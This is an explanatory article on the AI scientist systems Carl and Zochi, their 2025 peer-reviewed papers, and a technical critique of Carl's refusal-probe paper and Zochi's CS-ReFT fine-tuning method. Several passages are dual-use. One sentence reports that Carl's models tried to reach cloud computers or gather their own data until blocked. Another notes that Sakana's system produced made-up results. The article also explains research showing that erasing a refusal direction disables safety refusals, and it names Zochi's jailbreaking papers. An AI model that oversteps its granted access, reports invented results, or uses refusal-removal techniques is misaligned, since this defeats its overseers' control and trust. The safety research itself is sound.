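# Zochi and Carl: machine learning papers written by AI systems and accepted by peer review in 2025

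## The two companies, their papers and the review they passed

In the spring of 2025 two small American companies, Autoscience and Intology, announced that their AI systems, Carl and Zochi respectively, had produced machine learning papers that passed peer review, in which other researchers in the field vet the work. Both are AI scientist systems, which are built around language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and meant to carry research from the idea through the experiments to the finished paper. Carl's papers and Zochi's earliest ones went to workshops, the smaller events attached to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. A later Zochi paper entered the main programme of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on how computers process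 human language.

The announcements came at a time when other evidence suggested that AI systems could not yet write good papers. In 2024 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI had introduced The AI Scientist, which could generate a hypothesis, run the code and write up the result for as little as $15 a paper, according to Sachs (2026) in *AI researchers are coming*. Sakana AI had also built an "Automated Reviewer" to score the papers, so the early assessments of their quality came from the company's own software. Outside the company, Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and found several critical shortcomings. Sachs lists the worst as unfinished sections, thin or outdated references, and numerical results that were wrong or made up. Beel and colleagues likened the system's output to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student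 rushing to meet a deadline", but they saw promise in its speed. They estimated that the student would need at least 20 hours for what the software did in three and a half, at a cost of $6 to $15.

So in February 2025, an informed reader could believe that an AI system could carry out the steps of research cheaply, but that the papers it produced were poor. It was still unclear whether human reviewers would accept one.

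### The companies and what they submitted

Autoscience, in full the Autoscience Institute, is a startup in San Mateo, California. Eliot Cowan, its chief executive and a founder, previously worked on machine learning projects at MIT and at X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company Alphabet. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reported that Carl began when Cowan had several final projects due for machine learning seminars. He found the process repetitive and wrote software to see how well a language model could think up ideas, read the literature, implement something and write the paper. The company says it aims to condense ten years of AI research into one. It has since turned towards business customers. Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reported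 that it had added a commercial product, Mira, which builds research ideas into a customer's own models.

Intology appears to be the smaller of the two companies. Built In's *Intology*, a company profile on a jobs site, lists 2025 as the founding year, Mountain View, California, as the head office and two employees. Intology describes itself as a research lab automating discovery. Andy Zhou and Ron Arel appear together as authors on one of Zochi's papers. Arel, a co-founder of Intology, lists a degree in computer science and cognitive science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, research at Intel Labs and Stanford, and a job as founding engineer at Mindy.

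Carl's papers came in two batches. On 3 March 2025, AI News (2025) reported that ICLR's "Tiny Papers" track, for very short submissions, had accepted Carl's work, and that Autoscience had already withdrawn the papers while conferences worked out rules for AI authors. Three of the four papers Autoscience submitted were accepted, according to both Buntz's April article and Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). None of these three accounts gives the short papers' titles or names the workshops that accepted them, so readers can't look them up.

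The second batch was a single full-length paper, which Buntz reported on 26 April. An improved version of Carl wrote it, starting from an idea in the earlier submissions. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* examines how early in a language model's answer one can predict that the model will refuse a request. ICLR's website lists the paper with its abstract but without the name of the workshop.

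The record for Zochi is easier to follow. SCOPE, an ICLR workshop, accepted Zochi's paper *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), which proposes a way to adapt one language model to several tasks without letting the tasks interfere with each other. Zhou posted the text publicly on 13 March 2025. Another ICLR workshop accepted *Siege*, which presents a method for "jailbreaking" language models, or getting them to produce answers they were trained to refuse. According to Intology's announcement, Zochi then reworked the method and ran more experiments, and ACL accepted the resulting paper under the new name *Tempest*.

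| System | Paper | Venue | Type of submission | Outcome | Date | Withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | Four short papers (titles not given in press accounts) | ICLR 2025 workshops | Tiny papers | Three accepted, one not | Reported 3 March 2025 | Yes, by Autoscience |
| Carl | *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* | ICLR 2025 workshop | Full-length workshop paper | Accepted | Reported 26 April 2025 | No withdrawal reported |
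| Zochi | *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-Tuning* (Zhou and Arel) | SCOPE workshop, ICLR 2025 | Workshop paper | Accepted | Posted 13 March 2025 | No withdrawal reported |
| Zochi | *Siege* | ICLR 2025 workshop | Workshop paper | Accepted | Conference held April 2025 | No withdrawal reported |
| Zochi | *Tempest* (a reworked *Siege*) | ACL 2025 | Main-conference paper | Accepted | Conference held 27 July to 1 August 2025 | No withdrawal reported |

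The seven acceptances cover at most six lines of work. *Tempest* is a second, larger version of *Siege*, and Carl's full-length paper grew out of one of the short submissions. This is acceptable because most workshops publish no formal proceedings, and human researchers routinely try out an idea at a workshop before sending a fuller version to a conference.

### How review works

Machine learning papers go through double-blind review, in which authors remove their names and affiliations from the version they submit and never learn who reviewed it. This is meant to keep reputation, friendship and rivalry from influencing the reviewers' judgement. The anonymity also meant that the reviewers of Carl's paper did not know, as Undark notes, that one of its authors was software.

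The organisers then assign each paper to several reviewers, who are unpaid researchers from the same field. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives it a score. For example, Sakana AI's one accepted paper at an ICLR workshop in 2025 received scores of 6, 7 and 6. In the early 2025 round to which most ACL authors submitted, the organisers had 11,720 reviewers and every paper received at least three reviews, according to the front matter of the proceedings (ACL, 2025).

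Reviewers mostly judge the text. They ask whether the idea is new, whether the experiments fit the claim, whether the comparison with earlier methods is fair, and whether somebody else could repeat the work from the description. They seldom repeat it themselves, and Cowan told Buntz that human reviewers often lack the time to reproduce results. This matters particularly for papers by AI systems. Testers had found invented numbers among the faults of Sakana's first system, and a reader who has only the PDF may well miss plausible ones.

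The authors answer the reviewers' reports in a rebuttal, where they can correct a misreading, concede a point, or supply an experiment that a reviewer asked for. Reviewers may then change their scores. A more senior researcher, the area chair, reads the reports and the exchange and writes a meta-review, which gives an overall judgement and its own score. Intology reports that *Tempest* received a meta-review score of 4.

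At ACL, reviewing and acceptance are separate stages handled by different people. A shared service called ACL Rolling Review collects the reviews and the meta-review. The authors then choose whether to "commit" the reviewed paper to the conference or revise it and try a later round. In 2025, 169 senior area chairs made recommendations on the committed papers based on the reviews, the meta-reviews and the papers themselves, and the conference's four programme chairs made the final decisions. At a workshop, the organisers recruit the reviewers and decide which papers to accept, usually within a few weeks, and many workshops leave out the rebuttal.

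### Tiny papers, workshop papers and conference papers

"Accepted at ICLR" can mean different things, the lightest being acceptance of a tiny paper. ICLR ran a separate Tiny Papers track in 2023 and 2024 to attract under-represented, under-resourced and beginning researchers who might not have the means to submit a full paper, according to its *Tiny Papers in 2025* (2025). In 2025 it dropped the track and asked individual workshops to take short papers, with each workshop setting its own page limits and criteria. When AI News refers to "the Tiny Papers track" at ICLR, it must therefore mean short-paper tracks inside the workshops.

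One such workshop, on the joint evolution of humans and AI, had a *Tiny Papers Track* that allowed two pages of main text, plus references and appendices. Reviewers would not read past the limit. A submission could be a new but simple idea with an experiment, a follow-up to somebody else's published paper, or a position paper. Reviewers checked whether the paper discussed the relevant literature, communicated clearly, justified its conclusions and described its methods well enough for a reader to reproduce them. They then gave it one of five ratings, from "High Impact" down to "Needs Clarification". The middle rating, "Clear, Correct, and Reproducible", was for papers that met the criteria but were not predicted to influence the field. Submissions were due on 10 February and decisions on 3 March.

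That workshop also required the first or last author to belong to an under-represented group, to work outside any funded research organisation, or to be submitting to such a conference for the first time. The accounts of Carl's short papers do not name their workshops, so it is unclear whether Autoscience faced a similar rule. But the company made its debut in a format that ICLR had designed as an entry point for newcomers with few resources, and which requires much less than a normal paper.

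A full workshop paper is longer, often four to nine pages, and has room for proper experiments and comparisons. Getting one accepted is still fairly easy. Intology puts the acceptance rate at workshops like those at ICLR 2025 at about 60 to 70 per cent. The company gave that figure while announcing its ACL paper, when it had good reason to stress how easy workshops are, but Sachs lends it some support, reporting that about 70 per cent of submissions passed the first round at the workshop Sakana submitted to. Neither figure separates very short papers from other workshop papers, so the acceptance rate for papers as short as Carl's is unknown.

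A long paper in ACL's main conference, by contrast, runs to eight pages of text before the references, has to pass the two-stage process described above, and stays in the permanent proceedings. ACL 2025 counted 8,360 submissions and accepted 1,699 (20.3 per cent) for the main conference and another 1,392 for Findings, a second tier of publication for sound work that misses the main programme. The 20.3 per cent rate counts many submissions whose authors never committed them to the conference after seeing the reviews. Of the 5,501 papers they did commit, about 31 per cent made the main programme. By convention, ACL uses the lower figure, as does nearly everyone who quotes the acceptance rate.

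Intology says leading conferences, including ICLR, usually have an acceptance rate of about 20 per cent. That may be a little low for ICLR, since UBC Computer Science (2026) reports that the 2026 conference accepted 5,355 of nearly 20,000 submissions, or about 27 per cent. The gap between workshop and main conference acceptance rates is wide with either figure.

### Who was first

Undark counted at least three companies and laboratories that promoted their first "AI-generated" results in 2025 alone, and its list did not include Intology. Each company used a different criterion for its claim to be first.

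AI News reported Autoscience's claim on 3 March 2025, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) cites the company's announcement, "Meet Carl: The First AI System to Produce Academically Peer-Reviewed Research". Autoscience based the claim on a workshop's acceptance of a very short paper. It also allowed for some human help, since its staff had worked on the language and the related-work section of Carl's debut paper. Cowan later put the claim more carefully, telling Buntz that, to his knowledge, this was the first time that "legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research" had passed peer review. By this he meant research with a real hypothesis, tested to scientific standards.

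Sakana AI made a rival claim in the same month. The company maintains that its system had already been first in another sense, because the 2024 version showed that software could automate machine learning research from end to end. In 2025 it added a test by human reviewers. Strictly read, the title of Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* claims a first only for that system, but Autoscience clearly took it as competition. Sakana's standard for authorship was stricter, since it submitted its papers unedited. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one of the three was accepted.

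According to Buntz, Autoscience replied that Carl had the better acceptance rate (three of four against one of three). It added that Carl's papers had gone through meta-review and had been submitted to ordinary workshops, whereas Sakana had chosen a niche venue devoted to negative results. The acceptance rates prove very little, because distributing the four acceptances at random among the seven papers would give Carl three or more of them in 13 cases out of 35, more than a third of the time. The point about meta-review has more substance, because Sakana's paper passed only the first round of review.

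A harder problem for both companies is whether a workshop paper counts as peer-reviewed at all. Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning quoted by Sachs, said that not all scientists would see Sakana's paper as an actual peer-reviewed article. If that is true of a full workshop paper, it applies even more to Carl's tiny papers.

Intology's claim avoids this difficulty because it concerns the main programme of ACL, which nobody disputes is peer-reviewed. In its announcement, Intology concedes that several groups, itself included, had already got AI-generated work into workshops, but it claims that Zochi produced the first paper by an AI system to pass peer review "independently" at an A* conference. A* is the top grade in CORE, an international ranking of computer science conferences, in which workshops generally get a C. Neither Autoscience nor Sakana claims to have had a paper accepted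 to a main conference programme. The word "independently" is doubtful, because by Intology's own account people made the figures, fixed the formatting and wrote the rebuttal without Zochi, and the rebuttal is part of the review that the paper had to pass.

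## What Carl's accepted papers found

Four of Carl's papers passed review, but nearly all the public information about their content concerns the full-length one. The three short papers can't be traced, so their research questions, methods and results can't be given here. Buntz (2025), in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*, linked to one of them as an example in an editor's note of 17 March, but neither named nor described it. The full-length paper grew out of an idea in the short submissions, so at least one of those probably dealt with how language models refuse requests, though it could have been the one that reviewers rejected.

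AI News reports Autoscience's account of how it checked the papers before submitting them. Staff read every line of Carl's code, reran the experiments and assessed whether the ideas were new. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere then verified the work at a hackathon. Reruns would guard against invented numbers, but the account is the company's own, and AI News names none of the outside researchers and gives no figures from the reruns. A rerun also shows only that the code produces the same output again, not that the experiment was a good test of the claim.

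Cowan told Buntz that Carl's models often tried to connect to cloud computers or collect their own data, and that the company had blocked them from doing so "for these experiments". The papers presumably used existing datasets, then.

### Reading a refusal from a hidden state

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* examines how early in an answer the refusal forms, and whether it comes from surface cues or a deeper representation of the context.

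A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on the tokens that came before. The list for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and repeats the process. The hidden states therefore contain whatever the model has computed so far about what should come next, but nobody can tell what that is by looking at the numbers.

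To get at that information, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the hidden state. Carl's paper used logistic regression, which is about the simplest kind. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number and p is the estimated probability that the model will refuse. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and that training had settled on weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a b of −1. Then w·h is 2.5, the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Since that is above one half, the probe would predict a refusal.

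Training such a probe involves running many prompts through the language model, recording the hidden state and whether the model then refused, and adjusting w and b until p fits the recorded outcomes. With thousands of weights to adjust, a probe can fit almost any small set of examples perfectly, so it needs to be tested on prompts kept out of the training. Carl's probe was right on 93.1 per cent of such prompts.

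The probe can only separate predicted refusals from predicted answers with one flat boundary through the space of hidden states. If a probe this simple works on new prompts, the hidden state must already contain the information in a fairly plain form.

It is less clear which hidden state the probe used. The abstract places it at "the very first assistant token", which could mean either the piece of formatting that opens the model's turn or the first word of the answer. Refusals often begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and helpful answers often begin with "Sure", so a probe applied at the first word could do well just by telling "Sure" from "I". Good results at the formatting would be more interesting, because the probe would have to predict the refusal before the model had written anything.

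### What 93.1 per cent means

The probe's 93 per cent accuracy means little without the share of refusals in the test set, which the abstract doesn't give. If the model refused 80 per cent of the test prompts, a program that ignored the hidden state and always guessed "refuse" would score 80 per cent, and the probe's gain over it would be 13 points. If the model refused half of the prompts, the gain would be 43 points.

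| Share of test prompts refused | Score for always guessing "refuse" | Share of the guesser's errors that a 93.1% probe avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 93% | 93% | 1% |

The probe's errors could also be very unevenly distributed. An accuracy of 93.1 per cent on 1,000 prompts means 69 mistakes. If the model refused 800 prompts and all 69 mistakes were among the 200 it answered, the probe would be wrong about more than a third of the answered prompts.

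The abstract doesn't give the size of the test set either. A score of 93.1 per cent could mean that the probe got 27 prompts right out of 29, or 931 out of 1,000. With 29 prompts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 98 per cent.

Researchers in this area often take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. The model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones, so a probe can predict refusal by detecting that a prompt is harmful, or that it has the style of a particular collection. A classifier given only the words of the prompt might do nearly as well. This matters for the paper's question about surface cues and deeper representations, because a hidden state can carry both kinds of information and a high probe score doesn't show which kind the probe used. Better evidence would come from harmful prompts that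 the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" a program on a computer.

Other researchers have since shown that the distinction is real. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the hidden states that tracks whether a request is harmful and a separate direction that tracks refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

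Later work has nevertheless supported Carl's basic finding, using a measure that doesn't depend on the share of refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A probe on the hidden state of the first token predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of at least 0.85. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so blind guessing gets 0.5 whatever the share of refusals. Their figure isn't comparable with Carl's 93.1 per cent, but it makes it likely that Carl's probe had detected a real signal.

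### Changing the hidden state

A probe can only show that a hidden state is correlated with a refusal. Carl's paper therefore also reports experiments that altered the initial hidden states, which according to the abstract could "decisively flip model decisions". This claim is stronger than the one about prediction because it concerns what causes the refusal.

It is also harder to assess, because the abstract gives neither the share of answers that flipped nor the size of the changes. A large enough change to a hidden state will disrupt almost anything a model does, so a model may stop refusing only because it has started to produce gibberish, without complying with the request. A convincing experiment would compare the change with a random one of the same size and check that the model still wrote sensible answers.

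### How much was new

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the closest earlier work, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), ten months before Buntz reported the acceptance. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and recorded the hidden states at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. At every layer and formatting token, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of hidden states. They kept the direction that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

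When Arditi and colleagues erased that direction from the hidden states, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. Because that method can mislead, they also had a separate model judge whether the answers were harmful.

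The weights w in a logistic regression probe are a direction in the same space, and moving a hidden state along w raises or lowers the predicted chance of refusal. So Carl used a different method to look for much the same thing as Arditi and colleagues, either at the same point in the text or one token later. Arditi and colleagues had already reported that altering the hidden states could switch refusal on and off in 13 models. Carl's abstract doesn't name a model.

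Other research was consistent with this result. A 2024 paper from Princeton and Google DeepMind, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the same ICLR, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as the blogger finisky explains in *ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper*. Carl's result is also to be expected because a chat model that doesn't reason first must settle on refusing or complying before it produces its first token, which is the starting point of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* If the decision comes that early, the hidden state should contain some trace of it. In reasoning models, however, that paper finds that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses, so the start of the final answer is no longer the natural place to look.

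Against this background, the abstract's statement that the formation of refusals "remains underexplored" is hard to defend. Carl's paper could add a measurement of how well a very simple classifier predicts refusal from a single position. That is a small contribution, but small contributions are normal at workshops. BuildingTrust, a workshop at the same conference, accepted a similar paper, *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz et al., 2025). Chrabaszcz et al. found that the final hidden state of the last token was enough to detect malicious prompts reliably with few false alarms, and that classifiers trained on the later layers all did about equally well. Their classifier predicted whether a prompt was safe, while Carl's predicted whether the model would refuse it. Carl's paper was comparable to theirs in topic and claims.

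Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single signal. Minionese also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals that occur because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same effect, which the paper explains by a shared core with additions specific to each kind of refusal. A probe like Carl's could therefore do well on dangerous requests but miss the refusal when a user asks a model without internet access for today's weather.

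### Reviews and withdrawals

The press accounts quote no reviewer of Carl's papers and give no scores, and ICLR's listing of the full-length paper includes no reviews, so an outsider can't tell whether any reviewer of the paper on refusal asked about the share of refusals or brought up Arditi and colleagues. Much more is known about the reviews of the rival paper from Sakana AI. In his March article, Buntz reported that it only just cleared the acceptance threshold, that one reviewer wanted a more precise account of how it embedded hidden states, and that another found contradictory claims about attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate tokens to one another.

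AI News reported on 3 March that Autoscience had withdrawn Carl's papers from the ICLR workshops to prevent "unnecessary controversy". These were the three accepted short papers, since there was no reason to withdraw the one that reviewers had rejected. Buntz reported the full-length paper's acceptance less than eight weeks later, during the conference, and mentioned no withdrawal. Together with ICLR's listing, this suggests that Autoscience withdrew the three short papers and left the longer one in the programme.

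Buntz does not say when Autoscience submitted the longer paper, so it may already have been under review on 3 March or been submitted later. Either way, the company withdrew other papers by Carl in March because conferences had no guidelines for AI authors yet, then went ahead with one in April. Neither Buntz nor AI News reports that any guidelines had appeared in between.

A listing is good evidence that a paper was in the programme, but not that anyone presented it. None of the press accounts describes a talk or poster on any of Carl's papers. The three short papers, which were withdrawn, almost certainly had neither. Undark's January 2026 article mentions their acceptance but not their withdrawal, so readers could easily assume they appeared at the conference.

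## Zochi's paper on fine-tuning language models

Zochi's first accepted paper presents Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning (CS-ReFT), a method that alters a language model's hidden states to teach it several skills at once. Carl's full-length paper also altered hidden states, but to see whether a refusal would flip. Zhou posted Zochi's paper under the heading "Zochi Generated Preprint", with an acknowledgement crediting the system with the idea, the experiments and the writing. The full text is public, so anyone can compare the paper's claims with its description of the method.

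### Fine-tuning and interference

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. Zochi's experiment used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that in its basic form continues a text and needs more training before it follows instructions reliably. It has about 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Changing all of them takes a lot of memory, so researchers have developed ways to train far fewer. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

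Training one model for several skills is also difficult because the skills depend on the same weights. Training that improves the model's arithmetic, for example, can make its summaries worse. Zochi's paper calls this cross-skill interference. Some variants of LoRA try to reduce it by keeping the weight corrections for different tasks at right angles to one another. Zochi proposed doing something similar to the hidden states instead.

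### Editing a hidden state

CS-ReFT builds on LoReFT, a method that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024). LoReFT leaves the model's weights as they are. It changes the hidden states at a few chosen tokens and layers while the model is running, and the later layers continue from the changed version. The edit is

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. Each row of the matrix R is a direction in the space of hidden states, and Rh measures how far h extends along each of those directions. Wh + b computes how far it should extend. The bracket is the desired values minus the current ones, and Rᵀ converts that difference into a change to h. Training sets R, W and b.

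The rows of R are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so RRᵀ = I. Multiplying the edited state by R then gives Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b. The edit therefore gives the hidden state the desired values along the chosen directions and leaves its components perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and R has the single row (1, 0), then Rh is 2. If the desired value is 5, the gap is 3 and the edited state is (5, 1).

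An edit with four directions, called a rank-4 edit, has 4 × 4,096 numbers in R, as many in W and four in b. The total is 32,772, the same count Wu and colleagues give for this kind of edit.

### Several edits and a router

CS-ReFT trains four separate edits, which are supposed to specialise in different skills, and adds them up:

h′ = h + Σ αᵢRᵢᵀ(Wᵢh + bᵢ − Rᵢh)

Each αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how strongly edit i applies. A small neural network, the router, sets these values for each prompt. Its first layer reduces the 4,096 numbers for the prompt's first token to 2,048, and its second layer reduces those to four. In the experiment, an output above 0.5 switched on the corresponding edit. In the paper's example, the router would switch on two edits for an instruction that needs both arithmetic and sentiment analysis.

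Wu and colleagues had already combined edits. They split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four directions, then trained one group to finish English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. With both groups switched on, the model answered a question about reducing air pollution with a list of suggestions in German. The researchers demonstrated this on a few prompts, without scores, and chose which groups to switch on themselves. Zochi's main addition, the router, was a sensible next step.

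### The AlpacaEval result

The only test in the paper is AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer to the same instruction. The win rate is the share of answers that this second model rates above the reference.

| Model or method | Win rate | Share of parameters trained | Approximate number trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.30% | n/a | n/a |
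| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.10% | n/a | n/a |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.40% | n/a | n/a |
| Llama-2-7B, all weights trained | 80.93% | 100% | 6.7 billion |
| Llama-2-7B with LoRA | 81.48% | 0.1245% | 8.4 million |
| Llama-2-7B with RED | 81.69% | 0.0039% | 260,000 |
| Llama-2-7B with DiReFT | 84.85% | 0.0039% | 260,000 |
| Llama-2-7B with LoReFT | 85.60% | 0.0039% | 260,000 |
| Llama-2-7B with CS-ReFT | 93.94% | 0.0098% (as stated) | 660,000 |

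RED and DiReFT are two other ways of editing hidden states. CS-ReFT's answers failed to win 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.4 per cent for LoReFT. With 805 instructions, chance in their selection might explain a gap of about three percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain this gap of 8.3 points.

The small model's win over GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that ran early versions of ChatGPT, is indirect, because the two models' answers were never compared directly. In the AlpacaEval setup that Wu and colleagues used, GPT-4 was the judge and the reference answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. If Zochi used the same setup, GPT-4 preferred the small model's answers to the reference answers more often than it preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The score doesn't show that the small model is better at, say, mathematics or programming.

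All eight comparison scores in Zochi's table match those in *ReFT* to the second decimal place, so they almost certainly come from there. Reusing published scores is normal, and Wu and colleagues took several of theirs from earlier papers. But the comparison is only fair if the new experiment ran under the same conditions, and Zochi's paper leaves most of them out. It doesn't specify the judge, the reference model, the training data, the rank of the edits, the layers they apply to or the number of runs. Wu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, and averaged two runs. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge while choosing their settings and GPT-4 for the final scores. A different judge could easily change a win rate by several points.

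Such judges also tend to favour longer answers. Zochi's paper cites, for AlpacaEval, work that proposes a correction for this, but the scores from *ReFT* come from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which lacks the correction. Zochi's paper doesn't make clear which version produced the 93.94 per cent.

Some of the gain may also come from how the settings were chosen. Wu and colleagues chose theirs on a separate set of instructions and warned that researchers in this area often tune their methods on the test itself. Zochi's paper doesn't explain how the system chose its settings. If Zochi tried many variants and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score, the reported figure would be too high.

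### The parameter count

The gaps above make the result hard to judge. The paper also contains contradictions and claims that its formulas don't fully support. The objections below are based on the paper's description of its method, not on a published critique.

The paper claims that CS-ReFT trains only 0.0098 per cent of the model's parameters. Llama-2-7B has 6.74 billion, so that is about 660,000. The router alone needs far more:

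- First layer: 4,096 × 2,048 weights + 2,048 biases = 8,390,656
- Second layer: 2,048 × 4 weights + 4 biases = 8,196
- Total: 8,398,852

That is nearly 13 times the number the paper claims for the whole method. The router must be counted because the paper defines its figure as the percentage of trainable parameters and states that the router trains together with the edits.

The paper also claims that CS-ReFT needs 12.7 times fewer parameters than LoRA, but the total is higher than LoRA's. The router alone comes to 0.1246 per cent of the model, compared with 0.1245 per cent for LoRA's entire correction, and the edits add to that.

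There are two likely explanations. The paper may have counted the edits but left out the router, since 660,000 parameters would be enough for about 20 rank-4 edits, or four skills at five layers each. Or the program may have used a much smaller router than the text describes. Four rank-4 edits and a router with about 130 units in the middle, instead of 2,048, would also total roughly 660,000.

The sum above uses only the paper's text, so it shows that the paper is inconsistent but not whether the published figure or the description of the router is wrong. If the figure omits the router, it is too low by a factor of about 14, though CS-ReFT is still small, at under 0.14 per cent of the model. If the router was smaller than described, the figure may be right, but a reader who followed the description would build a different network. The code could settle the question. Intology keeps a public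 repository for Zochi's research, and *Zochi (Intology)* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of AI scientist systems, lists its contents as code and a technical report for an earlier version of the system.

Intology repeated the figure in a post on X, writing that CS-ReFT let the small model surpass GPT-3.5 "using only 0.0098% of model parameters". In *An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader took this to mean that the language model had become several orders of magnitude more efficient. Intology's wording makes this misreading easy, but the percentage refers only to the parameters that training adjusts. The model still uses all 6.7 billion of its original parameters to answer a prompt, plus the edits and the router.

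### What the router can see

The router's input is a more serious problem than its size. According to the paper, the router reads the embedding of the first token. A hidden state draws only on its own token and earlier ones, so the first token's hidden state contains no information about the rest of the text. In Llama-2's standard setup, the first token is also always the same start-of-text marker.

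A router attached there would receive the same 4,096 numbers for every prompt, so it would always return the same four values. Leaving out the marker might not help, because developers often put each instruction into a template that begins with the same words.

If the router worked as described, it applied the same edits to every prompt. Their sum is then a single fixed edit with the same mathematical form as DiReFT, one of the methods in the comparison table. The high score could still be real, but routing would not explain it. The program may instead have read a later token or an average over the whole prompt, and the code would show which.

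How the router was trained is also unclear. Switching an edit on or off at 0.5 is a sudden jump, and ordinary training needs gradual changes to show which way to adjust a weight. The paper mentions that the αᵢ can instead vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Perhaps the training used smooth values and the test used the switch, but the paper doesn't specify this.

### Subspaces that overlap

The directions in one R span a subspace, a flat slice of the full space of hidden states. The paper claims that CS-ReFT keeps each skill's subspace "disjoint", so that one edit doesn't overwrite another's changes. It bases this claim on the orthonormal rows of each R. But that condition applies within each R separately. It keeps the arithmetic directions at right angles to one another, and does the same for the sentiment analysis directions, but it doesn't prevent the two subspaces from overlapping.

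Two vectors in the plane illustrate this. The first skill has the direction R₁ = (1, 0), as in the earlier example, and the second has R₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so each meets the condition on its own, but their product R₁R₂ᵀ is 0.6, whereas it would be 0 if they were at right angles.

In the same starting state, h = (2, 1), the value along R₂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If 2 is exactly the right value for the second skill, that skill's edit changes nothing. With both edits switched on, the first skill's edit still moves the state to (5, 1), which raises the value along R₂ to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. The second edit doesn't correct this, because the formula computes both edits from the original h. CS-ReFT is meant to prevent this interference.

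In practice the overlap might be small. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical product of about 0.016 rather than the 0.6 above. But training changes the directions, and could bring them closer together if two skills benefit from the same feature of the hidden state. The paper's training objective has no term to discourage overlap between different Rs. It includes only the errors on the tasks and an optional penalty for switching on too many edits.

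*ReFT* already contained a simple remedy. Wu and colleagues took both of their groups of directions from one matrix R with orthonormal rows, so every direction in one group is at right angles to every direction in the other. Four rank-4 edits would need only 16 such directions out of 4,096. This would protect the skills only at the layer of the edit, however, since later layers mix the whole hidden state again.

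### One score for all the skills

Interference occurs when learning one skill makes another worse. Measuring it requires a separate score for each skill and a comparison between a model trained on that skill alone and one trained on several. Zochi's paper argues that following instructions involves many subtasks, such as reasoning and common sense, but it reports a single AlpacaEval win rate without breaking it down by subtask. It also doesn't name the four skills that the four edits are supposed to have learned.

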